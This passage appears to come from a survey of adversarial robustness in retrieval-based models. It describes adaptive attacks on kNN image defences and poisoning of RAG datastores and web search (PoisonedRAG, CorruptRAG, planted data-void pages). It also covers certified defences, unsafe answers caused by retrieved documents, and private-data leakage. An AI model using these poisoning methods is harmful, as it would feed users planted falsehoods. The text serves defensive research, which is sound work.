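Retrieval interferes with gradient attacks because the set of neighbours changes in jumps. Suppose three of an image's five neighbours are cats and two are dogs. A tiny change to the pixels leaves the same five neighbours in place, so the vote stays at 3 to 2 and its gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change might replace a cat with a third dog and flip the answer. That harmful image is still just as close to the original, so an attacker can try to find it with a different method.

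*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine relied on hidden or misleading gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

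Similarly, gradients can pass through all of RaCNN except the retriever, and Zhao and Cho write in a footnote that they believe this adds to its robustness. But given what Athalye and colleagues found, the blocked gradients are also a reason to doubt the measured gains until somebody has attacked RaCNN with a method that works around them.

One such method replaces the jump with a smooth slope. If a stored example lies at distance d from the altered image, and the farthest neighbour that gets a vote lies at distance η, the attacker can pretend that the example casts a partial vote of

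1 ÷ [1 + exp(4 · (d − η))]

With η at 1, a dog at distance 1.2 has no real vote, but its pretended vote is 0.31. Moving the image to a distance of 1.1 raises the pretended vote to 0.40, while the real vote remains zero. This gives the attack a gradient to follow, so it can bring the dog inside the circle of voters.

### Breaking Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, used this method on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Deep kNN), a defence by Papernot and McDaniel. Deep kNN searches for similar training images at several layers of a network instead of one and adds up their votes. It also gives each answer a credibility score, which compares the level of agreement among the neighbours with the levels seen on a set of held-out images, so that the system can reject suspicious inputs.

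Papernot and McDaniel had already tested Deep kNN with an attack that took the defence into account. They chose one training image from another class and tried to make the altered image match it at the network's first layer, hoping that the later layers would then match too. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that matching a particular image is unnecessary, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class.

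They tested both attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 75 neighbours per layer, and let each pixel change by up to 0.2 of its range. Deep kNN's accuracy was 98.83% on unaltered digits, 88.91% under the older attack and 17.44% under the new one. When pixels could change by up to 0.3 of their range, accuracy fell to zero.

The credibility score caught many of the altered digits. But rejecting every answer with a score below 0.1 reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST, and still let through 28% of the images from the weaker of these two attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't designed their attack to get past the score.

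An attacker can also get around the missing gradient by training a small network to imitate the neighbours' vote and following that network's gradients, as *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did. The table compares this attack with an ordinary iterative attack that did not account for the lookup.

| Images | Unaltered | Ordinary iterative attack | With the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
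| Digits (MNIST) | 98.89% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.35% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| Clothes (Fashion MNIST) | 90.28% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

The ordinary attack alone caused most of the damage. Deep kNN looks up neighbours using the network's own internal vectors, so an altered input that causes the network to make an error often causes the lookup to return the wrong neighbours too. Hidden gradients added only 3 to 11 points of protection in this experiment.

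### How large a change does the attacker need?

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) searched for the smallest change to an image that made each classifier fail, because accuracy at one fixed limit on the size of the change gives little information about that minimum. A larger number in the table below means a more robust classifier.

They improved their 2019 attack, which had kept the target examples and the voting distance η fixed even as the altered image moved and got new neighbours. The new attack updates both as it goes. It also starts some searches from real images of a wrong class, to avoid getting stuck where there is no useful gradient.

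The comparison includes adversarial training, which uses no retrieval. It creates altered images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. All the results are for MNIST, and the datastore is the training set.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Change needed, 2019 attack | Change needed, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among raw images | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
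| Deep kNN, one layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Deep kNN, one layer, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

For the networks without retrieval, a different standard attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool the ordinary one and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained one. Judged by the 2019 attack, two of the retrieval methods beat adversarial training, and Dubey and colleagues' method clearly beat the ordinary network. Under the 2020 attack, no retrieval method matched adversarial training alone, and Dubey and colleagues' method was slightly easier to fool than the ordinary network.

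Deep kNN kept some advantage over the ordinary network, as did a vote among raw images, which compares pixels directly and has no network for the attacker to exploit. Zhao and Cho had suggested that searching by raw pixels would make retrieval very robust but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is acceptable on handwritten digits but not on photographs, where pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

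Sitawarin and Wagner stress that they tested only MNIST, and they don't conclude that the web-scale defence must fail on ImageNet. The defence they tested also weighted every neighbour equally and searched thousands of digits instead of billions of photographs. Still, the attack used in the original ImageNet tests lacked the improvements that made attacks more effective on MNIST.

### A later attack on photographs

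Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, extended the tests to small colour photographs and to a network that already had adversarial training. Their attack compares the altered image's average similarity to the nearest examples of its true class with its similarity to the nearest examples of every other class. It then lowers the share that belongs to the true class:

share = S_true ÷ [S_true + sum of S_other over the other classes]

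where each S is the exponential of the average similarity to that class. This is smooth, and unlike a vote it takes every class into account at once.

The table shows Deep kNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The last column gives its accuracy with the defence from the same paper, which also trains the network on images made to mislead the neighbour search.

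| Layers searched | AdvKNN attack | 2019 attack | ASK attack | ASK attack, after ASK training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 58.9% | 60.7% | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Fourth block | 50.5% | 50.8% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Both | 54.1% | 54.9% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

Relying on the two older attacks would have overstated Deep kNN's accuracy by 13 to 26 points. Keeping the searched layer secret hardly helped. An attacker who didn't know which of the two blocks the defence used could target both, and accuracy on the third block was then 38.6%, compared with 35.1% when the attacker knew.

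The results are consistent with a small benefit from retrieval. When Wang and colleagues attacked the network's own output with PGD, the adversarially trained network scored 31.7% and the one with ASK training 40.4%. Deep kNN scored 2 to 9 points higher than the output of the same network. But the attacks on the two differed, and a better attack on the neighbours could eliminate a difference of that size.

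Wang and colleagues also found that 87% of the photographs that withstood the attack had 50 nearest neighbours that all agreed on the right class beforehand, compared with 23% of those that did not withstand it. A lookup therefore protects typical members of a class better than unusual ones. Similarly, in the results on label noise, a vote is safest when nearly all the neighbours carry the right label.

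### Retrieved examples in prompts

Language models that retrieve solved examples face two kinds of attack. An attacker can change the question, for instance by swapping words for near-synonyms until the model misclassifies a film review. An attacker may also be able to change the examples, and leave the question alone. (Planting new items in the datastore is a separate threat, which the next section covers.)

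*Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks that alter the question and attacks that alter the examples. According to the summary in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), retrieving the examples helped against altered questions but could make the model more vulnerable to altered examples. Both results make sense if the model relies heavily on examples that resemble the question. A slightly reworded review still retrieves similar reviews with the right labels, which can steer the model back to the right answer, but the same reliance does harm when the similar examples are corrupt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with accidental errors.

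Yu and colleagues also propose DARD, a defence that adds attacked examples to the collection the retriever searches. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training. However, the defender must know roughly what the attacks will look like.

Adding more examples may not weaken an attack on them. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that changing only the examples could mislead a model, and that more examples could make it more vulnerable. One likely reason is that each added example gives the attacker more text to alter. In a vote among neighbours, by contrast, each altered neighbour controls only one vote.

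Well-chosen examples may also do little for questions that people have written to be tricky. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on eight adversarial datasets. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same. Adding explanations to the examples improved accuracy by more than 6% over the baseline methods. Strategies for choosing better examples work well on ordinary test questions, but here they scored 8% lower than adding explanations. Examples that only look similar to the question may not show the model what to check, because two sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning, as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" do.

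These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the vulnerability of the models they tested may not carry over to the models of 2026.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

There seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 in which an attacker adapts to this kind of retrieval defence, although a wider search might find one. Research on other defences continues to show why such tests are necessary. *ATAC* (2025), which describes a method for correcting altered images given to CLIP, states that an evaluation must include adaptive attacks, especially when part of the defence has no gradient. It tests its own method against two attacks that have access to all the method's settings.

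*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) deals with attackers who have no access to the model's gradients, so they send many slightly different inputs and watch how the model's scores change. The paper reports that the leading defence against these attacks, which operates while the model is in use, was still vulnerable once the attacker adapted to it. A retrieval system that returns confidence scores would give such attackers useful information, even if its retriever and datastore stayed secret.

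## What security weaknesses does a datastore add?

An attacker who can't change a model's weights or its users' questions can still change its answers by adding text to its datastore. Anyone can publish a web page, and an employee can add a file to a company's collection. In laboratory tests from 2024, five planted passages among millions produced the attacker's answer to a chosen question about nine times in ten. The attack often becomes much weaker when several retrieved passages contain the true answer, and some defences then offer a mathematical guarantee. But if nobody else has written about a subject, claims from a single planted page can appear in the answers of commercial chatbots.

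Even if no one plants text in a datastore, private text in it can leak, and some models answer harmful questions more readily when they have documents in the prompt.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

A planted passage works only if the retriever selects it for the target question and the reader model bases its answer on it. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), passages that the retriever always returned but that contained no answer succeeded on 3% of questions from Natural Questions. Passages written only to influence the reader model's answer made up just under half of the retrieved texts and succeeded on 69% of questions.

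Dense retrievers are also vulnerable because one text can have a vector close to those of many questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, planted such texts among 2.6 million passages. The table shows the share of new questions from Natural Questions for which at least one planted text ranked in the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
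|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ColBERT (longer planted texts) | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |
| BM25 | not reported | not reported | 0% |

With 500 planted texts, less than 0.02% of the collection, every single-vector retriever tested returned at least one of them for at least half of the questions. Planted texts also worked in domains they weren't built for. When fifty texts were built to target Contriever using questions from Natural Questions, at least one reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions about finance.

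But the attacker needed the retriever's weights. Texts made for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related one, and never on one from a different family. They also read unnaturally, so a simple filter could catch many of them, although Zhong and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to write fluent ones. When each text had to begin with a fixed false claim, the success rate of ten texts against Contriever fell from 98.1% to 59.6%. These figures measure only retrieval, not whether a reader would have believed the claim.

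### Five passages among millions

PoisonedRAG targets particular questions, such as making a system answer "Tim Cook" when someone asks who runs OpenAI. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the question but couldn't see the datastore or query the reader. In the black-box version, the attacker had no access to the retriever either. The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the system retrieved five passages per question.

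| Dataset | Texts in the datastore | Planted share of retrieved passages | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% | 92% |

Across eight readers, success ranged from 88% to 99%. Without the attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

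These results are less surprising than they look, because the reader receives only the five passages that the retriever selects from the millions in the datastore, and nearly all of those five were planted. On HotpotQA, all five were. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages, because the additional ones were legitimate.

### When true passages compete

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the system retrieves more planted passages than correct ones. It proposes CorruptRAG, an attack meant to work without that advantage.

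*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on standard datasets and on expanded versions with extra passages containing the right answer. These are the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two versions of CorruptRAG.

| Attack | Natural Questions | With extra true passages | HotpotQA | With extra true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
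| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

The paper's summary lists CorruptRAG-AS among the attacks that stay effective, but its results show this only for CorruptRAG-AK. The extra passages also nearly eliminated three attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, their success rates fell from 59–87% to at most 5%.

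The true passages seem to do more than fill retrieval slots. In the expanded Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's passages had a retrieval score of 0.48, the same as the purely persuasive passages in the original experiments, but they succeeded on only 11% of questions, compared with 69% for the persuasive passages. The two experiments differ in other ways, since PoisonedRAG also did worse in the benchmark on the standard dataset, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the content of the true passages matters a great deal.

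A datastore usually contains many true passages about a well-known subject but may contain only one about a rare fact. Questions about rare facts, for which retrieval is most useful, are therefore also among the easiest to poison.

The benchmark's seven defences gave limited protection. Methods that try to detect planted text made little difference against most attacks, and methods that combine detection with other measures only partly reduced the damage. The newest laboratory tests use stronger readers, but their conditions still favour the attacker. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, tests its defence on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with five planted passages per question, the same number that its standard system retrieves.

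### Planted pages on the live web

An attacker on the web has to get a real search engine to return a planted page, a step that some tests leave out. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes the search returns the page and studies only what the model does with it.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested both steps on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They published one page about each of 56 "data voids", subjects with little or no reliable coverage. They then asked questions containing the relevant terms, as a user might after hearing about an obscure supplement on a parents' forum.

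The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source. The rate was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines. It must have been far lower for new sites that were not submitted, perhaps 8% if the three kinds of site were equally common. Sceptical wording in the question helped only slightly, and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

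Getting a planted page to appear in a response is a weaker result than making the model repeat a falsehood as fact, because the researchers counted a page even if the response only listed its link. Still, only 26.8% of the responses that cited or used the planted content included a warning.

Whether planted content gets cited also depends on its subject. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

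The best-known case in deployed systems is a demonstration by Thomas Germain of the BBC. In an account reposted by SoylentNews, he describes spending 20 minutes on an article for his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim, within 24 hours according to *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* (The News International). Google told Germain that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam. It later stated in its spam policy that manipulating AI search output breaks the rules, according to *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules* (India TV News).

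Harmful pages also reach users outside tests by researchers and journalists. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study by the firm Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The report doesn't show whether the sites' owners tried to influence chatbots or the search engine simply retrieved the sites.

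### Reading each passage separately

When all the passages share one prompt, a planted passage can affect how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. In the simplest version, each answer is a vote, so one planted passage controls only one vote.

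Suppose a system retrieves five passages, one of which is planted. If a passage doesn't contain an answer, the model's output indicates this and doesn't count as a vote.

| The four honest passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the planted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three give the right answer, one gives none | 3 | 1 | Right |
| Two give the right answer, two give none | 2 | 1 | Right |
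| One gives the right answer, three give none | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| One gives the right answer, one makes the same error as the planted passage, two give none | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

If three honest passages give the right answer, nothing the attacker writes in the one planted passage can change the result. If only one does, the system has no basis for preferring it to the planted one. The result is safe whenever the top answer among the honest passages leads by more votes than there are planted passages. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person relying only on the passages would face the same limit.

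Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free text needs another method because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer again from the remaining ones, without the passages.

For short answers, the keyword method keeps a word only if it appears in at least a fifth of the separate answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers, a word must appear in two, so a single planted passage can't introduce a new word. With five answers or fewer, one appearance is enough, so the attacker's word is kept. The method therefore also needs enough passages that contain an answer.

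A second version computes next-word probabilities from each passage separately, then adds them up. This resembles the sum in the original RAG model, except that every passage has equal weight, so ranking first gives a planted passage no extra influence. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. For long texts, if the totals of the top two words are too close, the system uses the word that the model would choose without retrieval.

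### The guarantee and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the planted passage contains and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker fully knows the defence. Unlike the results for image defences that later attacks broke, this figure doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to attack the system.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions per dataset and 50 biographies, using ten passages from Google Search. The guarantee covers one planted passage. RealtimeQA asks about recent news. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and biographies are scored for quality out of 100.

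| Task and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, votes | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies, keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
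| Biographies, probabilities | 71.8 | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimated) |

With Mistral 7B, certified accuracy was 71% on multiple choice, 37–38% on short RealtimeQA answers and 26–29% on Natural Questions. The largest loss on clean question-answering data was 7 points, for Mistral with the probability method on RealtimeQA. Reading the passages in groups of three removed this loss but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage could then corrupt a whole group. With Mistral, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

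For short answers, the guarantee covers only about half of the questions that RobustRAG answers correctly on clean data, though the rest are not necessarily vulnerable. When one of ten passages was a planted PoisonedRAG passage, Llama 2 with the keyword method still answered 64% of RealtimeQA questions and 55% of Natural Questions correctly, while ordinary RAG fell to 9% and 33%. Clean passages in the same prompt therefore don't always protect a small reader, especially on news that wasn't in its training data.

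The guarantee also requires a limit on the number of planted passages. It no longer holds when five of the ten are planted, and an attacker who owns several websites could get several votes. Questions that require combining facts from two passages are also difficult because the model never reads the two together, and Xiang and colleagues leave these for future work. Separate reading offers no protection in a data void, where the planted page may be the only source.

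### Poisoned examples in a neighbour vote

Classifiers that vote among stored examples have a similar guarantee without any added defence. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, consider an attacker who can add, remove or change training examples. If the leading label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, then, ignoring a rule for ties, the answer can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

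⌈(s_a − s_b) ÷ 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The division by 2 is there because a poisoned example can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. With 15 neighbours split 12 to 3, the lead is 9 and the classifier tolerates four poisoned examples.

On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, certified accuracy was 22.9% higher with a vote among all examples within a fixed distance of the input than with bagging, and 40.8% higher than with another defence that trains many separate classifiers. One poisoned example can corrupt several voters in those two methods, but only one in a neighbour vote. Part of the advantage comes from certifying several inputs together, since an attacker with a limited number of poisoned examples might be able to change any one answer but not all of them.

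Under the formula, tolerating 1,000 poisoned examples for a single input requires a lead of at least 2,001 votes, and so at least that many neighbours. This works for a dataset with thousands of similar digits, but not for a rare class. Better vectors also help. On CIFAR-10, using CLIP's vectors raised certified accuracy by 43.0% with 500 poisoned examples.

### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

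Adding documents can change which questions a model answers, even if nobody has tampered with the documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models from 2023 and 2024, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe without documents | Unsafe with harmless documents | Unsafe with harmful documents |
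|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe responses markedly more often with retrieval. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful material, and 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses followed harmless documents. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes it added its own knowledge despite an instruction to use only the documents.

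The instructions also differed between the two conditions, which may explain some of the change. But unsafe responses tended to rise as the researchers added more documents, so the documents themselves seem to matter. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to a task that looks like summarising sources. Operators therefore need to test a model's safety with retrieval switched on. The models tested are old by 2026 standards, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that the effect isn't always large.

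### Private text in the datastore

A company may let outsiders query a model that can use its stored private documents. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested this setup with kNN-LM, a small GPT-2 and about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They tried to recover phone numbers, email addresses and web links using only the model's text completions and perplexity scores.

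| Use of the private emails | Perplexity | Personal details recovered | Longer texts largely recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Datastore only | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Both | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

The datastore alone leaked slightly more personal details than fine-tuning alone but fewer of the longer texts, so there is only weak evidence that storing text is riskier than training on it. Combining the two leaked the most personal details, by a clear margin.

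Replacing the personal details with dummy text in the datastore and in all the training text reduced the number the attack recovered to zero, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.51. When only the datastore was cleaned and the network that processes the user's prompt had been fine-tuned on the original emails, the attack still recovered between 16 and 23 details. This remedy works for phone numbers and addresses because software can find them. A confidential plan or a medical history described in ordinary sentences is much harder to remove, and mixing public text into the datastore or the training data helped only modestly.
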